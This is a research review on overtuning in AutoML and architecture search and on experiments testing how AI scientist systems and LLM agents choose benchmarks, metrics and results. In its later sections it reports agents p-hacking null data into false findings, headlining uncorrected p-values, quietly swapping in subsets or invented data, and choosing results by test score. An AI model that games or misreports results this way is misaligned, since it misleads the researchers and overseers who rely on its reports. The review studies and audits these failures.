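Collecting more data and validating more thoroughly are the most dependable remedies in these results. More data is often unavailable, though, and five repeats of five-fold cross-validation require training 25 models for every configuration. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study of 118 datasets in which setting aside extra data just to choose the final configuration made the final models worse, because it left less data for tuning. In their own analysis, stopping the search early reduced the frequency and severity of overtuning, but they consider the benefit small, and a search that stops too early can miss better configurations.

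Nagler and colleagues studied a remedy that takes less compute. Tuning software normally scores every configuration on the same split of the data. Reshuffling instead draws a new random split for each configuration, which often leads to a better final model.

The explanation is that, with a fixed split, similar configurations tend to have similar errors in their scores. If the validation rows are unfavorable to the best region of settings, every good configuration in that region scores poorly, and the search picks one from elsewhere. Reshuffling gives each configuration a different split, so at least one good configuration is likely to get a favorable one. But a poor configuration can also get a favorable split and be selected.

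Nagler and colleagues derive a bound on the expected loss that includes both effects. For large datasets, a single split that uses a fifth of the rows for validation has five times the error variance of five-fold cross-validation. Reshuffling leaves that variance unchanged but cuts the covariance between two configurations' errors to a fifth. Reshuffling has almost no effect on cross-validation, which already uses every row. In the bound, and in simulations with 10,000 repeats per setting, reshuffling helps when many configurations are nearly as good as the best and their errors aren't strongly correlated. When the best configuration is clearly better than the rest, reshuffling only makes the comparison noisier.

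On real datasets, a reshuffled single split led to about the same final test ROC AUC as five-fold cross-validation, while training one model per configuration instead of five. ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. For log loss with small samples, reshuffling usually made the final model worse. Reshuffling narrowed the gap between random search and the Bayesian optimizers, so how a system measures its candidates can matter as much as how it searches among them.

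Schneider and colleagues also found that the effect of reshuffling depended on conditions. Across all settings, it made overtuning very slightly more common. With a single split and ROC AUC, it reduced the odds of overtuning by 23%, but widened the gap between the winner's validation and test scores by 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the bird example in the section on theory, the winner's bias was also larger when each version was tested on its own sample. A loop that reshuffles may therefore make better choices but report a less accurate score.

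### Tuning that no log records

A replay can count only the configurations in the log. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, point out that much tuning happens earlier, when people preparing the data decide how to fill in missing values, whether to take logarithms and which features to keep. Many try several options and keep the one that gives the best result, often without realizing that this is tuning. They then leave it out of their reports and don't allow for it when they evaluate the model.

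Three ways of filling in missing values, two options for log transforms and two sets of features already make twelve pipelines. If all twelve were equally good, and each score had an independent standard error of 2 points, the best score would be about 3.3 points too high on average. The log of the search that follows wouldn't show this bias, and cross-validation within that search wouldn't remove it if the same rows had already guided the choice of pipeline.

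Preprocessing can also go wrong when a model is applied to new data. For example, a step that replaces missing values with the average has to compute that average from the training data and reuse it unchanged, because recomputing it on new data can invalidate the model. Sauer and colleagues note that studies often don't report their preprocessing, so other people can't apply the model correctly. A research agent's log that covers only the final round of experiments would similarly omit choices made in earlier rounds.

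### Weight sharing and rank correlation

Overtuning can occur even when every candidate gets its full training. NAS adds another source of error when it ranks networks by a proxy instead. In weight sharing, candidate networks reuse one common set of weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, describe a simple version:

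1. Build one large network that contains every operation the candidates can use.
2. For each small batch of training data, pick a candidate at random and update only the weights it uses.
3. After training, score thousands of random candidates on separate data, using the shared weights.
4. Take the candidate with the best score and train it again from scratch.

Fully training one image network in their setting took about four hours on a graphics processor (GPU), while weight sharing took, by a rough estimate, 0.8 minutes per candidate. However, the shared weights are a compromise among many networks, so a candidate that does well with them may not do well with its own weights.

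To test a proxy, researchers compare its ranking of architectures with their ranking after full training. A common measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, which *SGAS* (2019) uses to compare rankings from the search and the final evaluation. τ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.5 means the rankings agree on 75% of pairs.

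*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) applied this test to a set of 32 language networks, few enough to train them all. Training each one ten times took about 5,000 GPU hours. The ranking from shared weights had a τ of −0.004 with the true ranking, no better than a random ordering. For a set of image networks, τ was 0.195, or about 60% of pairs in the right order. Without weight sharing, the search methods beat random sampling on the image networks by a significant margin, which suggests that the proxy was a large part of the problem.

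Other studies found more agreement. Yu and colleagues note that Bender and colleagues had reported a strong correlation in 2018, using a different way of training the shared weights and only a sample of the networks. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) found that shared weights followed the true ranking to some extent, but the agreement varied widely between runs, and the network they ranked first was really between 15th and 19th.

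Training each network separately for a short time is a more direct proxy, but it can also mislead. Li and Talwalkar followed four image networks from repeated runs of DARTS, a leading weight-sharing method of the time. The network with the lowest error after 100 passes through the training data had the highest error after 600.

### Random baselines and training tricks

If the proxy ranks networks poorly, an elaborate search may do no better than chance. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends checking this by comparing the search with random sampling, which returns one random network, and random search, which evaluates many random networks and returns the best.

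Li and Talwalkar compared random search with DARTS and ENAS, the method that introduced weight sharing. Earlier comparisons had limited random search to between one and 24 networks. Li and Talwalkar gave it about as much computing as DARTS, enough for more than 300 language networks or 700 image networks when they stopped weak candidates early. In the table, perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the next word. Lower values are better in both columns.

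| Method | Language test (perplexity) | Image test (error) |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| Random search, stopping weak candidates early | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |

The ENAS image result comes from its best run, while the others are averages over repeated training. Random search with weight sharing appears to do best on the language task, but a second attempt with new random seeds gave 56.5, so the better result could easily have been luck. Six complete attempts on the image task averaged 2.92%. Li and Talwalkar also compared settings by their error on the image test set before choosing the final network, so the 2.85% figure is slightly optimistic. The results support the conclusion that random search came close to the leading methods, and much closer than earlier comparisons had suggested.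 Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers from major conferences and found that none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly, since all of them omitted the random seeds.

In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight search methods with random sampling on five image datasets. They trained the networks from each method in the same way as random networks from the same search space. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the method did worse than the average random network. On CIFAR-10, the standard image dataset for this work, the largest improvement was 0.69 percentage points.

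Changes in training had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained eight random networks with procedures that ranged from simple to elaborate. The elaborate ones used altered training images, longer training and a wider network. Accuracy differed by more than 3 points between the simplest and the most elaborate procedure. With the best one, a random network reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result. They concluded that most of the recent gains had come from people improving the training procedure. Researchers who introduced a new search method together with a better training procedure could easily credit the search with the whole gain.

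The networks in these search spaces were also similar in quality. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random networks from the space that DARTS searches, and all scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. They also trained 32 networks twice with different random seeds. The two rankings had a τ of 0.48, so about a quarter of the pairs changed order when only the seed changed. When candidates are this close, even full training ranks them unreliably unless each one is trained several times.

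Yu and colleagues' results for the standard search spaces are slightly more favorable to the search methods. On images, ENAS and a method called NAO beat random sampling by 0.35 and 0.42 points, more than chance would explain. On language, neither ENAS nor DARTS differed reliably from random sampling, and NAO did worse. All of these results date from 2019 and apply to the methods and search spaces of that time. They show that good final accuracy is poor evidence for a search method when nearly every candidate would have scored well.

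### Zero-cost proxies and counting parameters

Zero-cost proxies score untrained networks. *CoRA-NAS*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that they take 10 to 700 milliseconds per network, about a hundred-thousandth of the time needed for full training. *Neural Architecture Search without Training* describes one that passes a batch of 128 images through the network. Many units either pass a signal on or output zero, so each image produces a pattern of ones and zeros. The proxy counts the positions in which each pair of patterns differs and combines the counts into a score. The idea is that a network that already responds differently to different images will learn to tell them apart more easily.

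Testing these proxies takes little compute because researchers have already trained every network in some search spaces and published the results. *ZAPS* (2026), for example, looks up the accuracies of 15,625 networks and trains nothing. The table below lists several τ values. The rows cover different sets of networks, so only the four zero-cost rows, which share one benchmark, are directly comparable. The last column assumes no ties.

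| How the networks were ranked | Networks | τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | 32 language networks | −0.004 | 50% |
| Shared weights | Image networks | 0.195 | 60% |
| Zero-cost proxy, Fisher | NAS-Bench-101 | −0.190 | 41% |
| Zero-cost proxy, SynFlow | NAS-Bench-101 | 0.250 | 63% |
| Zero-cost proxy, NEAR | NAS-Bench-101 | 0.520 | 76% |
| Combination of zero-cost proxies, FENAS | NAS-Bench-101 | 0.658 | 83% |
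| Full training, repeated with a new seed | DARTS search space | 0.48 | 74% |

The NAS-Bench-101 figures come from *FENAS* (2026), whose own method uses 424 fully trained networks to learn how to combine proxies. On that benchmark, a search that relied on the Fisher proxy would have found better networks by reversing the proxy's ranking.

Anyone can count a network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, without running it. Larger networks tend to be more accurate, so the count is already a fair proxy for accuracy. According to the CoRA-NAS paper, no single zero-cost proxy reliably beats counting parameters or arithmetic operations across different kinds of search space. Some proxies measure much the same thing as the parameter count. The paper cites earlier work which found that SynFlow is essentially a smooth count of parameters.

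Other recent papers that introduce new proxies report similar comparisons. In *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025), a measure based directly on the parameters slightly beat the paper's new proxies on NAS-Bench-101. *InTrain* (2026) reports that its proxy has a τ of about 0.67 on NAS-Bench-201 and that counting operations remains competitive there.

CoRA-NAS improves on this by adding a little real training. It first averages the rankings from five measures that take little compute, one of which is the parameter count. It drops a measure whose ranking conflicts with the others, without using any accuracies. It then briefly trains about 6% of the networks, estimates their final accuracy from the early results, and uses the errors in its first ranking to correct the scores of all the networks. The training uses about 1% of a full-training budget.

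On four image search spaces, CoRA-NAS achieved Spearman's ρ (another rank correlation with a maximum of 1) between 0.715 and 0.946, while every method it was compared with did markedly worse on at least one space. In the space where networks differ only in size, the untrained ranking didn't beat the parameter count, and the improvement came from the short training runs. Both steps worked poorly on a set of recurrent language networks. Agreement among measures that take little compute can identify an outlier but can't reveal an error that most of them share, so a system that builds its proxy this way still needs some results from real training.

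### Benchmarks that people have reused

Researchers test new proxies and search methods on the same few benchmarks year after year, so a whole research community can overfit to them much as a single search can. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, provides a large natural experiment because competitors submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public test set. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis of these competitions by Roelofs and colleagues, which found little evidence of substantial overfitting despite this reuse. Where models did generalize poorly, Roelofs and colleagues mostly attributed it to differences between the datasets. The description-length bound may partly explain the lack of overfitting, if most successful methods can be described in few words.

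This is compatible with the finding that one search in ten overtunes severely. The Kaggle analysis is mainly about the gap between scores on reused and fresh data, and a search can pick the wrong configuration even when that gap is small. Overtuning also occurred mostly on small datasets, and the deep-learning tasks in PD1 showed very little of it.

Fresh data from the same source is also an easier test than a new problem. In Yang and colleagues' 2019 comparison, only one of the eight search methods did worse than random sampling on CIFAR-10, the dataset on which researchers had tuned most of the methods. On the other four datasets, the methods did worse than random sampling in 12 of 32 comparisons. The progress on CIFAR-10 may have been real, but much of it didn't carry over to other images.

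## Experiments on how AI scientist systems choose benchmarks, metrics and results

Unlike the AutoML and NAS tools in those reanalyses, an AI scientist system can choose its own benchmarks and metrics, and it decides which of its results go into the paper. To find out what drives these choices, researchers can change one of the system's inputs, such as a published score, and check whether the choice changes too. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports four experiments of this kind on AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, another open-source system that can go from a literature review to a finished paper without human help.

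### An invented task

Luo and colleagues invented a task called symbolic pattern reasoning so that a model's familiarity with existing benchmarks would not affect the results. A language model that has read about a benchmark in training might choose it because it is popular, or do well on it by recalling the answers. Each example in the new task is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colors. A hidden rule that combines several conditions determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". For example, the rule may accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles, its fourth symbol is red and its number of squares is even.

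The researchers generated both the rows and the rules, so no model could have seen the data in training. They could also set the difficulty of each dataset and add a known number of wrong labels.

### Choosing benchmarks

For the first experiment, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets, each harder than the last because it had longer rows, more symbols or a more complicated rule. They gave the datasets random five-letter names, shuffled the list for each run, and invented a best published score for each dataset, with higher scores for easier ones. The system had to pick four datasets for evaluating its method, based only on the names and published scores.

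Agent Laboratory picked datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs. In 82.4% of those, it took the first four on the list, which a random choice would do about once in 5,000 runs. Without the published scores, the figure was 79.6%. Because the list was in random order, this favored neither easy nor hard datasets. In practice, though, whoever writes the list would determine the evaluation.

AI Scientist-v2 named its datasets in only about a third of its 1,000 research plans, although the instructions asked it to name them. The table shows how difficult the datasets it chose were.

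| Published scores | Easy | Moderate | Standard | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 18.0% | 17.9% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| Shown | 47.1% | 16.4% | 11.5% | 9.0% | 15.9% |

When the scores were hidden, the system had no information about difficulty, so its choices were bound to be spread fairly evenly. Showing it the scores therefore caused the shift toward easy datasets in the second row.

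AI Scientist-v2 preferred datasets on which earlier methods had supposedly scored well, so it seems to be picking easy tests to make its own method look good. Luo and colleagues also state that the systems avoided benchmarks on which their own methods did well. That claim is about the systems' own scores, and the experiment can't support it, because the researchers recorded the choices before any experiment ran, when those methods had no scores. For the same reason, it can't show whether either system would drop a benchmark after a bad result.

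An easy dataset wasn't clearly the self-serving choice, because the task was to beat the published score, and a high published score leaves less room for improvement. The instructions also asked the system to justify its choice partly by how the benchmarks fit its algorithm's strengths, which could encourage it to pick favorable benchmarks.

### Scores that should have been impossible

The second experiment looked for data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the method during development. Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, either in the validation and test sets only or in the training set as well. A classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would get every flipped label wrong, so it would score 80% or 70% on the test. A much higher score would mean the system had seen the test labels or used different data.

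The researchers found no leakage in 20 runs of each system, but AI Scientist-v2 reported test accuracies between 97% and 100% in four of its runs. In those four runs and one other, it had used only part of the supplied data or generated new data. Agent Laboratory used a subset in one run and made up a dataset in another. In its logs, it gave faster training or prototyping as the reason. It disclosed neither change in its papers, and AI Scientist-v2 also sometimes left such changes out of its papers.

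The effect on readers is much like that of leakage, because the number reported as test accuracy comes from a different test than the one the paper appears to describe. On data without a known ceiling, a score of 100% would have looked like a success. Comparing scores with the ceiling still didn't catch every case, since Agent Laboratory's run with made-up data scored 66%, below the 70% ceiling.

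### Choosing between two metrics

To test whether the systems report whichever metric looks better, Luo and colleagues needed two equally reasonable metrics that could disagree. They defined shape-weighted accuracy (SWA) and color-weighted accuracy (CWA):

SWA = total number of distinct shapes in the correctly classified rows / total in all rows

CWA = total number of distinct colors in the correctly classified rows / total in all rows

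Each row adds its own count, from 1 to 4, to these totals. Suppose one row has four shapes in one color, and another has one shape in four colors. A classifier that gets only the first row right has an SWA of 4/5, or 80%, and a CWA of 1/5, or 20%.

The researchers then mislabeled 30% of the test rows that contained all four shapes, which lowers SWA more than CWA. In other runs, they did the same with rows that contained all four colors, which lowers CWA more. They also varied which metric the instructions mentioned first. The table shows what each system reported in ten runs under each condition.

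| Mentioned first | Worse metric | Agent Laboratory | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWA | SWA | SWA only: 10 | Both: 5, SWA only: 2, neither: 3 |
| SWA | CWA | SWA only: 10 | Both: 4, neither: 6 |
| CWA | SWA | Both: 10 | Both: 6, neither: 4 |
| CWA | CWA | Both: 7, SWA only: 3 | Both: 7, neither: 3 |

Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate selective reporting. No run reported CWA alone, as a system that reported only the better metric would have done whenever the CWA score was better. When the instructions mentioned SWA first, Agent Laboratory reported only SWA, even if the SWA score was worse. Its logs show that it chose SWA while planning, before it had any results.

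AI Scientist-v2 reported neither of the two given metrics in 16 of its 40 runs. It used substitutes such as the F1 score (which combines two kinds of classification error), training loss or a measure of its own. This was partly because the instructions called for metrics "like" the two given, although they later required results on "the provided metrics". Even so, papers from these runs report different measures for the same task, with no explanation.

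### Choosing which result to report

In the first and third experiments, the systems mostly made their choices before they had results. The fourth experiment tested how they choose among finished results. Both systems use a language model to score or compare completed experiments, and the winning experiment becomes the basis for further work or for the paper. The model's input includes the test scores.

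Luo and colleagues chose five candidate results from each of 20 research projects, ranked from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). In the original version, better candidates had better training, validation and test scores. In the altered version, the researchers reversed only the test scores, so that candidate 1 had the worst and candidate 5 the best. An evaluator that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates in both versions. Each column of the table covers 200 trials, ten for each project.

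| Candidate | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best in training and validation) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst in training and validation) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

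Both systems used the test scores to choose, and AI Scientist-v2 relied on them more. The held-out test therefore served as a second validation set, so the winner's bias applies to it. This is the clearest of the four results, because only the test scores changed between the two versions. The problem is partly a design flaw, since an evaluator that never received the test scores couldn't use them to choose.

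The experiment doesn't measure how much the bias inflates scores in real papers. With five equally good candidates at 80% accuracy and a separate test set of 10,000 examples for each, the best test score would be about half a point too high on average. With 500 examples each, it would be about 2 points too high. The inflation would be larger for a system that runs hundreds of experiments or uses a smaller test set.

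### Auditing the paper, the logs and the code

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could detect these problems afterwards. They gave this auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a list of warning signs for each of the four problems. For each problem, they assembled 200 cases, half of which had it. Where natural examples were rare, they created them by hand, for example by editing a project's code so that the training data included the test set. The auditor judged every case twice, first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code as well.

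| Problem | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the paper alone was almost useless to this auditor. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of AI-generated research. The auditor received the logs and code together, so the study doesn't show how much each helped. Leakage inserted by hand may also be easier to spot than leakage that occurs naturally.

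Even with the extra material, the auditor missed 22% of the real problems and wrongly flagged 30% of the clean cases. If one project in ten had a given problem, the auditor would flag about 35 of every 100 projects, and only about 8 of those would have it. An audit like this can help a person decide where to look, but it can't establish whether a paper is sound.

All of these results come from two systems, one artificial task and models from 2025 or earlier. Agent Laboratory's methods were often poor. In the leakage experiment, eight of its 20 runs had test accuracies of 56% or less, where guessing gives 50%. Stronger models may plan more carefully, but they may also be better at finding a favorable result. Several experiments from 2026 test newer models, though mostly on statistical analysis in the social sciences.

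### Searching for a significant finding

In much of statistics, researchers judge a result by its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no real effect. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. An analysis fixed in advance will therefore find a significant effect in about 5% of datasets that contain none. Trying many analyses and reporting the most favorable one, known as p-hacking, raises that rate.

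Even when the research question is fixed, an agent can choose among many measures. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock-market data and the same six hypotheses. The agents differed widely in what they measured. For example, some measured trading volume in dollars and others in number of shares. Such variation isn't biased in itself, but it lets an agent choose among many defensible results.

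In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested whether agents take advantage of this. They simulated 100 trials, each with 2,000 participants, of an employment program that had no effect on anything. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, at two dates. They asked agents to explore the data and return one "compelling, defensible finding".

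| Model | Datasets with a significant finding |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

All of these findings were false. If the 18 outcome measures were independent, testing each one once would produce at least one significant result in 60% of datasets. Most of the agents ran many more tests than that. When they corrected for the number of tests they had run, Sol, Sonnet and Opus reported medians of 312 to 378. Luna also reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 datasets that used real data from three published studies, after the researchers had shuffled the treatment or invented one.

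The individual analyses were statistically sound. In a related test, the researchers took programs that Luna had written and ran them on thousands of new datasets with no effects. The programs returned significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The false findings came from choosing the analysis after seeing the results. The researchers encouraged this by asking agents for a compelling finding, although they also told them to discuss the exploratory nature of the result. A research loop that keeps whatever scores best creates similar pressure.

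The agents disclosed some of this searching. Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all of their significant findings for the number of tests, and Luna corrected 58%. But they always returned an uncorrected p-value as the finding, and only 7% to 25% of the reports gave the corrected value in their opening, so someone who read only the headline would have been misled.

The corrections were also unreliable, because each agent counted only the tests it ran and left out others it might have reported if the data had looked different. On different samples from one dataset, Sol counted from 6 to 194 tests.

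### Measuring selection by rerunning the agent

People can't repeat an analysis as if they had never seen the data, but an agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how much the results influence the choice of analysis. They save the agent's final program and run it on many random subsamples of the data, which they sort by whether the program gives a p-value at least as low as the original. They then restart the agent on subsamples of both kinds and record how often it chooses the same analysis. This gives a selection multiplier:

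λ = probability of choosing the analysis when it looks this favorable / overall probability of choosing it

The method corrects the reported p-value by multiplying it by λ. If λ is 1, the results had no influence and the p-value doesn't change. In the simulated trials, Luna chose its original analysis again in 10.1% of favorable subsamples and 0.31% of the others. The median λ was 19, which would turn a p-value of 0.01 into 0.19. With 640 reruns for each dataset, the method lowered Luna's rate of false findings from 98.0% to 5.1%. But when the researchers added a modest real effect on employment, the corrected test detected it in 49.5% of datasets, compared with 78.8% for a test fixed in advance.

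Gunsilius and colleagues also gave agents the data on 410 fast-food restaurants from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage, and asked each agent for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. Luna reported that a higher minimum wage raised employment, with a p-value of 0.025. It chose the same analysis in 12.6% of favorable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, so λ was 1.72 and the corrected p-value was 0.043. A second model judged 98.5% of Luna's analyses in the reruns to be methodologically sound, so reviewing analyses one at a time wouldn't reveal the selection, which shows up only across many runs.

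Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a λ of almost exactly 1 on the same task. It explicitly declined to lead with the smallest p-value from about 30 attempts. It also mentioned the original study in 18.7% of its logs, but its λ stayed close to 1 when the researchers disguised the data. But the same model reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials, so good behavior on one task is weak evidence of good behavior on another.

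### Changing the rule that turns results into a verdict

An agent can also reach a favorable conclusion without finding better numbers. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did 20 runs with neutral instructions and another 20 with instructions to try several defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

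With neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs. When told to select supporting results, it reached that conclusion in 18 of 20. Its estimates changed much less. The share of significant results in the hypothesized direction rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be chance. Codex's supporting verdicts rose from 3 to 5, which could also be chance.

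The instructions mainly changed how Claude Code drew a conclusion from its estimates. Under neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans set a rule in advance, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the other instructions, only 8 plans did, and the number of conclusions that quoted such a rule fell from 10 to 2. The rule is part of the metric because it determines what counts as success. Checking only the estimates would have missed most of the effect.

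Explicitly asking agents to find support for a hypothesis seems to affect their conclusions more than giving them an opinion about it. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to adopt the belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, neither the average estimates nor the verdicts changed detectably. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a similar pattern in 4,946 analyses by four older models. Describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The share of supporting verdicts was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, among agents explicitly encouraged to search for support than among agents told the hypothesis was implausible.

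Bertran, Fogliato and Wu also had an AI auditor read the full transcript of each run. It rejected 57% of runs given the strongest encouragement to search, compared with 23% of those given neutral instructions. These rejections narrowed the gap in verdicts but didn't close it, because many favorable analyses were defensible on their own.

Findings about particular models can quickly become outdated. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an anti-immigration persona, 13 of 18 agents reported significant negative effects of immigration on support for welfare. In the same test, no Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna agent reported a significant result that matched its persona. Yet Luna produced false findings in 98% of the simulated trials.

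There is less evidence from ordinary use, and it is mixed. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help staff compare versions of a product. In several sessions, the agent recommended dropping days with unfavorable results. Some users prompted this by asking whether there was a valid reason to remove a particular date. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined the code and model outputs from two AI research projects and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents began with more marketable claims and abandoned them in favor of negative results. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents hide or misrepresent experiments, and an agent that discloses every test can still report selectively by emphasizing the result that was most favorable by chance.

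## Held-out tests of overfitting by LLM research agents

An agent that reports its most favorable result may still have found a real improvement. Researchers can check by scoring its final choice on held-out data. Studies that do this seem to disagree, since some found that agents overfit badly and others found almost no overfitting. The studies differ in how much of the scoring data the agents could see and in who computed the scores. They also use "overfitting" to mean different things.

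### Submitting the wrong program

MLE-bench is a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions for testing agents. An agent trains models, submits predictions, and earns a medal if its test score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) tested four agents on 22 of these competitions, with 24 hours and one GPU per attempt. Each agent writes a program, scores it by five-fold cross-validation on the labeled data, and then revises it or starts another. At the end, it submits the program with the best validation score.

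One of the four, an earlier agent called AIDE, would have won more and more medals over the 24 hours judging by its own validation scores, but its medal rate on the real test leveled off and then fell slightly.

To measure how much the agents lost by choosing programs by validation score, Toledo and colleagues used test scores instead. When they used test scores only to choose the final program, medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. When they also used test scores to guide the search, the total gain was 9.4 to 16.6 points. The better final choice accounted for all of that gain for two of the agents and more than 60% of it for the other two. The agents had often already written a better program than the one they submitted. Submitting the top three programs by validation score and counting the best of them raised medal rates by about 10 points.

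These figures measure missed opportunities, as overtuning does in AutoML, not how much validation scores were inflated. An agent can miss its best program simply because several programs have similar scores and the validation set ranks them imperfectly.

The figures also overstate how much agents could gain by choosing programs better, because test scores are partly luck. Picking the highest test score among many programs and then awarding a medal for that same score favors programs that got lucky on the test set. The 9 to 13 points are therefore an upper limit on the gain from better choices and weak evidence that the agents memorized anything.

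Validation scores may be a better guide during the search than these results suggest. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) used the same software, with an agent that suggested 15 possible next programs at each step. When the agent chose among them without help, its final score averaged 0.684. The score reached 0.748 with an oracle that knew the suggestions' validation scores, and only slightly more, 0.759, with one that knew their test scores.

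### AIRA2 and the case for noise

Many of the same researchers at Meta then tested whether the late decline was really overfitting. In their earlier setup, every program came with its own evaluation code and could split the data differently. A lucky split or a bug could give a poor program a high score, and the search would go on to build on it. For *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), they built an agent whose evaluation works as follows:

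1. Before the search, the researchers randomly split the labeled data once, into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice. Every run uses the same split.
2. The agent sees the labels of the training data only.
3. When the agent submits a program, separate software runs it and scores it on the search data. The agent receives the score and never reports its own.
4. After the search ends, the last 10% determines which program to submit.

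The researchers record every program's score on the competition's test set, but neither the agent nor the software that directs the search receives those scores.

The researchers ran the agent on 30 MLE-bench competitions with and without this protocol. Their main measure was percentile rank, 100 × (N − R)/(N − 1), where R is the agent's place among N entries. An agent that beats every human entrant scores 100. Each figure in the table has a standard error of about 4 points.

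| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agent scores its own programs | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The agent that scored its own programs gained nothing from the last 48 hours, while the other kept improving, even though the protocol took away a fifth of its training data. (The paper's text gives the protocol's benefit as 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours, slightly less than the averages in its table imply.)

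The most informative comparison is between choosing the final program by its score on the search data and choosing it by its score on the untouched 10%. Test performance kept rising during the run with either method, and the difference between the two was marginal. If the agent had been overfitting to the search data, programs chosen by search score should have done worse on the test as the run went on, and choosing by the untouched 10% should have worked clearly better. Choosing by test score would have added only about 4 more points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorization, caused the decline in earlier work. They add that real overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more compute.

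The evidence that inconsistent scoring caused most of the harm is good, but "noise" here covers several problems. One example was a bug that gave perfect validation scores on any split of the data, an error that more data wouldn't average out. The protocol also changed four things at once. It fixed the split, hid the labels, moved the scoring outside and separated the final choice. The comparison between the two 10% sets isolates only the last change, which mattered little. Because the labels were hidden, the result can't show what an agent would do with labels it could read.

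This can be reconciled with the finding by Nagler and colleagues that AutoML tools sometimes choose better configurations when each one gets a new random split. In AutoML, the same evaluation code scores every configuration, but here the agent wrote new evaluation code for each program, so the scores could differ for reasons unrelated to the split.

### Rebuilding a result from 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues, whose description-length bound appears in the section on theory, looked for overfitting by examining how much an agent's result depends on the validation data. Another expert should be able to reproduce a gain from a short description if it comes from a sound method, but not if it comes from the peculiarities of thousands of validation examples, which a short description can't convey.

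They ran agents based on Claude Opus on eight tasks. Each task had a held-out set as large as its validation set.

| Task | Validation examples | Results rebuilt from 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from census data (Folktables) | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Classifying synthetic gene-expression data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Recognizing images, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
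| Recognizing images, 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| Generating images (CIFAR-100) | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Language modeling (WikiText-103) | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

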